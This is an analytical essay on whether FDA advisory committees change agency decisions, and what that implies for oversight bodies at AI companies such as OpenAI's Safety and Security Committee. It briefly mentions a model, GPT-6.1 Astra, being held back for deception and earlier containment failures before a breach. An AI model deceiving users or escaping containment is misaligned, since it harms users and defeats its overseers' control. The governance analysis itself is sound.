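*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The FDA took the action its advisers recommended 78% of the time. Zhang told BioWorld, in *FDA to advisory committees*, that she had often heard a figure of "more than 90%". The FDA disagreed more often when the committee was split. Conflicts of interest among members, media coverage and statements by public speakers had no detectable association with disagreement.

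News accounts agree that the FDA was stricter than its advisers more often than it was more lenient, but they differ on how much more often. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the FDA was stricter in 62 cases and more lenient in 21, so it was stricter in about three-quarters of the disagreements. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) describes strictness as only slightly more common, because the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. Both accounts are right, because committees voted for products much more often than against them, so similar rates produced very different counts.

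When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees about safety measures for existing products, such as a new warning on the label, it was usually less cautious than they were. Committees voted on such measures 27 times. The FDA departed from their advice 13 times, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take a measure the committee wanted within a year.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 cases where the two could be compared. This doesn't mean that the FDA had become more deferential, because the study's methods differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, who included medical devices and checked what the FDA had done within a year of each vote. Daval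 and colleagues also checked what it had done by 30 November 2022, more than twelve years after the earliest votes.

For new drugs, the FDA appears stricter than its advisers one year after the vote but more lenient by November 2022. After one year, it still hadn't approved 22 of the 149 drugs its advisers had supported, and it had approved 8 of the 66 they had opposed. By November 2022, only 5 of 147 supported drugs remained unapproved, and the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 opposed drugs, leaving 67% of them unapproved. The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.

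Some of those approvals came after new evidence. Among drugs that eventually reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. If a committee votes against a drug and the FDA approves it four years later, after the company runs a better trial, the case is a disagreement in the long-run count, even though the committee may have had exactly the influence it wanted. The one-year count is also misleading when the FDA accepts a committee's favourable advice but takes fourteen months to approve the drug, because that case is counted as a disagreement too.

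### How much they would agree by chance

Two people who each approve 70% of drugs at random, without looking at the evidence or talking to each other, will agree on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So 78% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If *v* is the share of votes that are favourable and *d* is the share of decisions that are favourable, then:

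- expected agreement = *v* × *d* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *d*)
- kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The published figures for Zhang's sample allow an estimate of how often the advisers' votes and the FDA's decisions were favourable. If the 62 strict decisions were 23% of the favourable votes, and the 21 lenient ones were 19% of the unfavourable votes, then about 267 of the 376 votes (71%) were favourable. The FDA's decision was favourable in about 226 cases (267 − 62 + 21), or 60%. At those rates, chance alone would produce 54% agreement, and kappa is about 0.52. Daval's counts for new drugs allow the same calculation without working back from rounded percentages.

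| | Zhang, all products, after one year | Daval, new drugs, after one year | Daval, new drugs, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes compared | 376 | 215 | 207 |
| Favourable votes | About 71% | 69% | 71% |
| Favourable FDA decisions | About 60% | 63% | 78% |
| FDA stricter than its advisers | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| FDA more lenient | 21 | 8 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54% | 55% | 62% |
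| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In all three columns, the FDA and its advisers agree much more often than they would by chance. But kappa could be equally high whether the advisers persuaded the FDA or both groups, being competent, read the same trial results and reached the same conclusion independently.

A committee with no influence on the FDA could still agree with it as often as these studies found. Suppose 700 of 1,000 drugs deserve approval, and the committee and FDA staff each have a 90% chance of judging any given drug correctly. The staff never learn how the committee voted, and the two groups make their mistakes independently. Both groups would approve 567 of the good drugs and 3 of the bad ones, and both would reject 243 of the bad drugs and 7 of the good ones. They would therefore agree on 820 drugs, or 82%, with a kappa of 0.60. Both figures are higher than those in Zhang's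 sample. If both groups were right 94% of the time, they would agree on 89% of the drugs, slightly more than Daval and colleagues found.

The 90% accuracy figure may be too high, because the FDA tends to consult committees about difficult products. But assuming that advisers and the FDA make mistakes independently underestimates how often they would agree, because a misleading trial would mislead both in the same direction.

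If votes only ever move the FDA towards the committee's position, the share of decisions they changed equals the observed agreement rate minus the rate there would have been without votes, which nobody knows. In Zhang's sample, votes changed about 24% of decisions (78 − 54) if agreement without them would have been no better than chance, and none if the FDA would have agreed 78% of the time anyway. The same reasoning gives a range from zero to about 26% for Daval's new drugs.

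Even the top of that range could understate what committees do, because researchers reduce each meeting to a yes or no. Zhang told Brennan that her method would miss members' hesitation about their votes. Daval and colleagues couldn't systematically check whether the FDA had approved a drug for the uses its advisers had in mind, because the questions put to them often didn't specify any. If a committee's worries led the FDA to approve a drug for fewer patients, or with a stronger warning, the count would show only that both sides favoured approval. A similar count at an AI company would record a model's release but not its safeguards.

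Some of the agreement may also come from the FDA influencing its advisers, since committee members read the FDA staff's analysis before they vote. Daval and colleagues consider several explanations for the high rate of agreement, including that advisers accurately predict what the FDA was already going to do and that the FDA organises the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

Two other patterns are suggestive but don't settle the question. The FDA overrules split committees more often. This may be because it takes a 12–1 vote more seriously than a 7–6 one, or because close votes happen when the evidence is ambiguous, which makes the FDA more likely to disagree with the committee whether or not the vote influences it. In six cases, a committee voted against a new drug, then voted for it at a second meeting before the FDA approved it. The FDA's decisions matched both votes, but the company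 had probably improved its evidence between meetings.

### Whether to ask, and what

The FDA held 50 meetings of its drug advisory committees in 2012 and 18 in both 2020 and 2021. It sent 59% of the new drugs it approved in 2011 to a committee first, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021, as Public Citizen reports from an earlier study by Daval and colleagues. The rate at which the FDA and its committees agreed stayed fairly steady throughout.

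Committees can therefore lose much of their influence while the agreement rate stays steady. Suppose they change the outcome for one in five of the drugs they review. They would change the outcome for about 12% of all drugs if the FDA sent them 59%, but only about 1% if it sent them 6%. The loss would be smaller if the FDA kept sending the cases where advice mattered most, but the agreement rate wouldn't show whether it did.

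Daval and colleagues mention some innocent explanations for the drop: meetings take a lot of work, the pandemic disrupted the FDA's operations, and the agency may have found other sources of advice. They point out, though, that the FDA could hold meetings online. Joseph Daval said in a press release that the decline raised concerns about how the FDA chooses when to use independent advice (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, goes further and interprets the pattern as strategic, with the FDA using committees for public legitimacy and avoiding them before controversial reversals.

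Some cases fit that suspicion. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised one without reconvening the committee. The FDA also rarely went back to its advisers before approving a drug they had voted against, even when there were new data to consider. An article in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter on drug safety, argues that Congress should sharply limit this discretion and make the FDA consult committees much more often.

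The FDA can also influence a committee's vote through the question it asks. In 2019 it asked its cancer drug committee whether to delay a decision on selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The committee voted 8–5 to wait. The FDA approved the drug anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from the larger trial, as MedCity News reports. If the FDA had asked whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for patients with no other options, some members might have voted differently on the same evidence.

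Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, wanted to rely less on votes. In February 2023, he told an industry meeting that the purpose of a committee "is not to produce gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approval, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. He had a point about the format, since cancer experts struggled to reduce their opinions to yes or no at the meetings examined in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. But a vote records where each member stands after a long discussion. Without one, officials can more easily find support for their own position in the transcript. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* proposes keeping the votes and defining when the FDA has to hold them.

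### Aducanumab

The best-known recent disagreement was over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). In November 2020 an advisory committee voted almost unanimously that the evidence didn't show it worked, but the FDA approved it in June 2021 (Craven, 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote Daval's study of 409 meetings.

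The FDA based its approval on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had voted on a different question, whether the trials showed that patients declined more slowly. The FDA rejected the committee's answer and approved the drug without asking it whether clearing amyloid was a good enough reason.

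The FDA's approval of aducanumab shows that even a nearly unanimous committee can't stop the agency from approving a drug. The approval's effect on later decisions is harder to judge. The criticism gave officials a stronger reason not to overrule advisers, which should give later committees more influence. But officials can also avoid such criticism by not consulting a committee. The number of new drugs that went to a committee was already low when the FDA approved aducanumab, so the controversy can't have caused the earlier decline.

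OpenAI's executives would face fewer consequences for overruling the SAG than the FDA does for overruling its advisers, because outsiders don't know what the SAG recommended. A resignation could draw attention to a dispute, as it did at Axon, but SAG members are employees, so they would be giving up their jobs rather than a part-time advisory role.

### When committee members follow each other

A 13–0 vote could represent the judgement of only three or four members if the others copied earlier votes, which economists call herding. A member who is unsure may reasonably assume that six colleagues who have already voted know something useful, but a copied vote gives the FDA no new information.

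The FDA cited this research when it changed its voting procedure in 2007. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* uses transcripts and minutes of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 to study the effects of the change. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% were afterwards.

Herding seems an obvious explanation, and Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, find support for it. They built a statistical model of how members vote, using the change in procedure to separate members' own assessments from the effect of seeing earlier votes. They estimate that about half of members would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. This willingness to copy changes a vote only when a member disagrees with earlier voters, so the share of votes that were copied may have been far below half.

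*Incentivizing Information Exchange* puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. When members could no longer wait to see how others voted, they had more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues knew. They asked each other a greater share of the questions, divided speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. After the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

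Recommendations also seemed to improve. A smaller proportion of the drugs that committees recommended under the new method later left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning. But this compares two periods, and the FDA was changing in other ways around 2007, so the voting method may not explain all of the improvement.

An older study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, complicates the herding explanation. It analyses meetings of the FDA's panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 at which the vote was not unanimous. Members seated later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority. If they had simply copied earlier speakers, they would have been in the minority less often. The pattern held even when everyone voted at once. Perhaps the first speakers framed the discussion and won over most of the room before the later speakers could make their case.

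Speaking order can affect a vote even when the evidence stays the same. This makes a committee's advice less reliable, but it could help researchers test whether votes influence the FDA's decisions, because it changes votes for reasons unrelated to the drug.

If a SAG chair states a view first and asks whether anyone disagrees, the group's unanimous recommendation might reflect the chair's opinion. AI companies could have members write their assessments before the discussion, which would take little extra effort and leave a record of who disagreed.

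### Committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after unfavourable votes, and rejected a third product after a favourable one. From 2020 to 2024, it disagreed with 16% of votes. The increase to 43% could be due to chance, because at a constant rate of 16% the FDA would disagree with at least three of seven votes about 9% of the time.

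The change in how the FDA used committees was probably more important. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said of meetings about individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", and called them redundant and a great deal of work. He later seemed to retreat from this and resigned in November, but Jefferies noted that all seven of the year's meetings had been held earlier in the year, and it attributed the pause largely to a decision to phase out such meetings. In the summer of 2025 the FDA had also tried using expert panels, a different format, to discuss antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. Critics found the panels one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a non-profit health research centre, told BioSpace that "it seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion".

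The phase-out did not last. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and by July committees were voting on individual drugs again. On 30 September the FDA (2026) launched a national search for new members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the search, has since resigned too, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner will replace him. An advisory system that depends on the goodwill of the agency's head can evidently change direction twice in little more than a year.

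Three votes in July 2026 show how differently a committee can relate to the agency it advises.

About three years after restricting four peptides (short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote) because of safety concerns, the FDA assembled a panel to reconsider them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favours wider access to peptides. The panel included experts who promote them (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The week before the meeting, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. A narrow majority of the panel then voted to let specialised pharmacies make all four peptides (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

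If the FDA follows that advice, a study like Daval's will count it as agreement. But when officials choose members who are likely to share their view and the vote is close, the choice of members may have decided the result. The SAG has a similar problem because OpenAI's executives appoint its members. The broader evidence about the FDA is reassuring but limited. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the FDA's decisions matched the majority of temporary members at 87.5% of meetings and the majority of permanent members at 80.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the FDA routinely chose temporary members to get the vote it wanted, the gap would probably have been larger.

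A week after the peptide vote, a committee considered Replimune's melanoma drug. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the FDA had already rejected the drug twice and that the agency's scientists still had concerns. The committee voted 10–3 that the trial results were interpretable and clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA's position before the vote was on record, which is rare. If the FDA approved the drug, that would be a visible change of course after advice, though the change of leadership in May could also explain it.

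Around the same time, another group of advisers voted against Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) describes the meeting as contentious. So a favourable committee vote was still not guaranteed in 2026.

### How to isolate the effect of advice

Comparing nearly tied votes is one way to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the evidence. In a committee of 13, a drug that wins 7–6 and a drug that loses 6–7 probably have evidence of similar quality, and the difference may depend on which members attended that day. If the FDA approved 70% of the narrow winners and 40% of the narrow losers, the 30-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of how much a majority recommendation raises the chance of approval. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. No published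 study seems to have applied it to FDA votes.

There are probably too few close votes for a precise answer. With 15 drugs on each side, a gap of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 34 points, so it would be compatible with no effect. With 100 on each side, the margin would shrink to about 13 points, but finding that many close votes would take decades at the current rate. Daval and colleagues found only five exact ties in twelve years. The FDA approved four of the five products, which may be a sign that it leans towards approval when its advisers give no clear answer.

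The comparison also measures only part of a committee's influence. A sensible official would treat 7–6 and 6–7 votes as almost the same advice. If FDA officials did so, the gap would be close to zero, even if the committee's discussion had changed their minds about both drugs. A large gap would show that a majority matters in itself, perhaps because overruling one looks bad.

A more direct method would be for FDA staff to record a sealed provisional decision before the committee meets, along with how confident they are and what conditions they would impose. They have usually finished a first review by then. Researchers could then count how often the final decision differed from the provisional one, and how often it had moved towards the committee's vote. Unlike the agreement rate, this would detect when the FDA narrowed the approved use or strengthened a warning. It would still miss influence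 that came before the meeting, because staff who expect a tough committee might write a tougher first review. Staff would also have to record their reasons for any change, because some changes would come from new data or pressure from their superiors.

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. The FDA could list the applications for which it was unsure whether to hold a meeting, then hold meetings for a randomly chosen half. Any consistent difference between the two halves would be an effect of consulting a committee, including changes that staff made because they knew a meeting was coming. The FDA could also hold a meeting for every application on the list but show officials the votes in only half of the cases. This would separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the discussion, but it would be difficult to do with public meetings. Either experiment would take many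 years at a dozen meetings a year, and patients' groups might object to a lottery over how carefully the FDA examines a drug.

Researchers can also look for events that affected committee advice for reasons unrelated to the drugs. Daval and colleagues left out 31 meetings that the FDA cancelled or postponed. If some of those fell through because of scheduling problems, the drugs involved would make a useful comparison group. But if the FDA cancelled a meeting because it had already decided about the drug, including that drug would distort the result. The 2007 change in voting procedure made unanimous votes much rarer without changing the drugs, so researchers could check whether the FDA became more willing to overrule its committees. But the change also improved the discussions, which may have made the advice more worth following.

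Where experiments are impractical, economists can model how committees decide. Canen (2024) uses transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how members with different preferences and initial opinions learn from the evidence, and when they stop gathering information and vote. Economists can use such a model to estimate how often committees make the right recommendation, which they can't learn from agreement rates. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what members want, and the FDA could still ignore a committee that is usually right.

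A sealed provisional decision would be the easiest of these methods to use at an AI company. Before the SAG meets, OpenAI's chief executive could write down whether to release the model, on what date, to which users and with which safeguards. The company would then compare that note with the final decision. An average effect would be harder to estimate than at the FDA because a developer has only a handful of major launches a year, but even a few notes could show whether a recommendation had preceded a change. With a note from early September and the SAG's recommendation, if it made one, outsiders could have answered most of their remaining questions about who stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

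## Whether the power to stop a release gets used

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model. On paper, this gives it more power than an FDA advisory committee, since the FDA can approve a drug that its committee unanimously rejected. In May 2026 the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. His testimony is some of the most direct evidence of reviewers changing a frontier developer's plans, although the public still doesn't know which models he meant.

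### From advice to a veto at OpenAI

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included four directors, one of whom was Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions most needed checking. The other members were the chief scientist and four other senior staff.

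That September OpenAI removed both problems, at least formally. Altman left the committee, apparently to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with three other OpenAI directors as members. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee on major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", would have the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. That wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

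The first launch OpenAI said the committee had reviewed was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September, but the board didn't sign the document granting the committee its powers until 15 September, so the committee probably had only an advisory role in that launch.

A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, and both made the SSC's powers a condition of not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same safety information as the company's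 directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not what stockholders would gain.

The California agreement lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A launch that reviewers can only halt goes ahead if they say nothing, whereas a company that needs their approval has to wait for an answer.

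This means Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require directors to consent before a launch, doesn't fully describe who can stop a model. How much it leaves out depends on the contract, which OpenAI hasn't published. The contract may cover every major launch, or only those that somebody classifies as a safety matter.

Because the SSC can act below the thresholds, it also has a wider remit than the Safety Advisory Group, which mainly applies the framework. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter says the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including effects on users' mental health. The SSC could therefore have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for being deceptive, even though deception isn't among the abilities the framework tracks.

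Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Kolter said more modestly that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also clearly gave an outside party an interest in those powers, since the nonprofit has to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, although it doesn't need the attorney general's consent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

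### What the committee has done with its veto

In November 2025 Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later, Kolter testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, had sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said nobody at the company had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

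The testimony helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against a claim that it no longer took its mission seriously. But Kolter was describing events that other people at OpenAI had witnessed, and the opposing side had a strong incentive to expose any false statement. His claim was also modest, and it is hard to see why he would invent two delays. The critics who quote him accept that the delays happened.

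Two formal requests in about 20 months is a low rate. If the committee reviewed one major launch a month, which is only a guess, it formally delayed a tenth of them. The informal delays may matter more. The SSC seems to work much like research ethics boards, which refuse very few studies but delay many more by asking questions.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may respect the committee, or know that they would lose a dispute with it. But the committee may also have asked for delays only when they would do the company little harm, or when the engineers wanted more time anyway. A two-week delay to a model with no competitor would be weak evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to hold back OpenAI's main product for three months while a rival was launching.

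No public evidence connects Kolter's two requests to the two postponements of OpenAI's open-weight model in the summer of 2025.

Kolter testified on 12 May, before the Hugging Face breach and the troubles with Astra, and there seems to be no public record of the committee using its veto since. The committee may have helped delay GPT-6 Astra or stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have credited it with either. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the breach, but Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures that led up to it.

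The same critics doubt that the committee has enough staff to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that anyone is employed to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the nonprofit's job, but it suggests that he wasn't thinking mainly about oversight.

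OpenAI's nonprofit would be partly responsible for a shortage of staff. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a disagreement.

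OpenAI has since strengthened the committee in one respect. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked for the US government on evaluating frontier models. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. A member who can read a Safeguards Report critically depends less on the staff who wrote it, and Christiano would presumably be reluctant to risk his reputation outside OpenAI on a bad launch.

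### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had earlier set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve their most capable models before either company put them in front of users. In late 2022, months before GPT-4 came out, Microsoft tested an early version of it on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Microsoft initially denied this. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported the claim, made by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and a Microsoft spokesman's statement that the tests in India hadn't used OpenAI's models. The spokesman then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had reviewed the tests only afterwards. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, described the same incident at the Musk trial,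 according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Companies rarely admit to skipping a safety review unless they did, so the report is very probably true.

Campbell was worried about the precedent, though she didn't think the model had posed a huge risk. She wanted processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. The board's later approval didn't address that concern. Users already had the model, so the reviewers could do little except ratify what Microsoft had done.

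There is less evidence for a second report, that Altman misinformed OpenAI's directors about what the joint board had cleared. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found it had approved only one. Documents could confirm this, but the claim seems to come from the side that later dismissed him. California Insider reports that Altman testified he "was not trying to deceive the board", which leaves open whether he gave the directors wrong information by mistake.

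Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked an expert on nonprofits to assume this was true and say what a board should do. The expert said no board should accept such conduct, but that answer isn't evidence that it happened.

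The Indian test shows that reviewers can veto a release only if they hear about it beforehand. Microsoft was able to run the test without winning an argument with the Deployment Safety Board, or even disagreeing with it.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They had the authority to do so because the nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed nothing to investors. He returned as chief executive five days later, after employees protested (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

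Employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake because they would soon be able to sell some of their shares. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors, testified that the board reversed course once staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back. Molo questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo stayed on and later joined the SSC.

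The directors didn't dismiss Altman to stop a model's release. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, according to Newsday, and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. TechCrunch lists the GPT-4 test in India among the board's concerns. But OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review found that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety. These accounts are compatible if the directors objected more to learning about the test late than to the test itself.

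The old board's failure is indirect evidence about whether the SSC could veto a release, and in one way it makes a veto look harder than it is. Employees who would revolt over losing their chief executive and a large payout might barely notice a month's delay to a model, and some would welcome it.

But the SSC's power to halt a release depends partly on the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors. If the company launched a model that the SSC had halted, removing them would be the nonprofit's strongest response, and their replacements might have to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was reinstated within days. The attorneys general of California and Delaware now have written commitments from OpenAI, and California's can take a dispute to court, which the directors in 2023 couldn't count on.

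### Anthropic's Trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power mainly over who sits on the company's board. Its trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, but they can't order a delay to a model's release. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. That majority could replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors tried to do, but this would be a clumsy way to stop one model.

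The Trust has a narrow veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk analysis, but there seems to be no public case of the trustees using it.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe for an experimental design, and it is reasonable not to make five unelected people permanently unaccountable. But it means that investors who were angry enough could use a procedure Anthropic already has and wouldn't need a staff revolt.

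The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the release and shares the final decision with the chief executive. The officer has a veto if both have to agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can go ahead regardless. No public disagreement between them has shown which arrangement applies.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to sideline than an ordinary safety manager, so Kaplan could probably block a launch if he wanted to. But he also has a large stake in Anthropic's success, and he publicly defended dropping the company's 2023 safety pledge. Someone who usually agrees with the chief executive will rarely need to use a veto, which offers little reassurance to outsiders who disagree with both of them.

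### Axon, Google and the threat to resign

Axon's ethics board had no veto. In June 2019 it advised the company, the leading American supplier of police body cameras, not to add face recognition to its cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon agreed and publicly ruled out such a product for the time being. The board's influence on this decision is uncertain, because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already said that face recognition wasn't accurate enough for police to act on. The company may have given up something it had no immediate plans to sell. Still, the public promise made it more awkward for Axon to reverse the decision quietly.

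In 2022 the board advised against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced its plan for drones in schools. Nine board members resigned over the plan, and Axon paused the project as their resignations became public.

Axon ignored the board's advice, then gave way, at least for a while, when most of the board's members resigned. Widespread criticism of the plan might have been enough to stop it anyway. But the public learned from the resignations that people who knew the company well thought it was behaving recklessly, which critics without inside knowledge couldn't have shown.

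Board members can influence a company by resigning, but only once. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise people on a watch list of about 7,000 faces. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, told a reporter that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. Axon had followed the board's 2019 advice for about six years. It may have stopped because face recognition was improving, and perhaps also because the people who gave the advice had left.

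Google's outside council on AI never gave any advice, so it offers very little evidence about whether advice works. Google announced the council's eight members on 26 March 2019 and, under pressure from employees, disbanded it on 4 April, before its first meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One other member had already withdrawn.

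At OpenAI too, employees used the threat of resignation most effectively, and they used it against the board. A safety reviewer who resigns alone has much less leverage. Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on how to control future AI systems, left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The board created the Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks later. His departure may have contributed to that decision, although OpenAI didn't say so. His departure doesn't seem to have stopped any release.

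### How much a veto adds to advice

Microsoft bypassed a body whose approval it needed, and Axon followed its advisers in 2019 when it didn't have to, so these cases don't divide neatly into strong vetoes and weak advice. It helps to consider the consequences an executive would face for going ahead without approval or against advice.

Let *V* be what the company gains by launching on time. Overruling advisers costs *A*, which includes bad publicity and the loss of people who resign. Defying a veto costs *D*, which also includes lawsuits, trouble with regulators and a fight with the board. If executives care only about these costs, then:

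- they overrule advice when *V* > *A*
- they defy a veto when *V* > *D*

A veto has more effect than advice only when the launch's value, *V*, lies between *A*, the value above which the company would override advice, and *D*, the value above which it would override a veto. Suppose, with invented figures, that *A* is $20 million and *D* is $1 billion. The company would delay a $5 million launch on advice alone. It would go ahead with a $200 million launch against advice, but not against a veto. It would go ahead with a $3 billion launch against either.

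So a delay to a minor model is poor evidence about the value of a veto, because advice alone would probably have been enough to cause it. It also follows that the attorneys general may have done more for the SSC by raising *D* than by describing its powers more clearly. In November 2023, *D* was low for a chief executive with the staff and the main investor on his side, whatever the company's legal documents implied.

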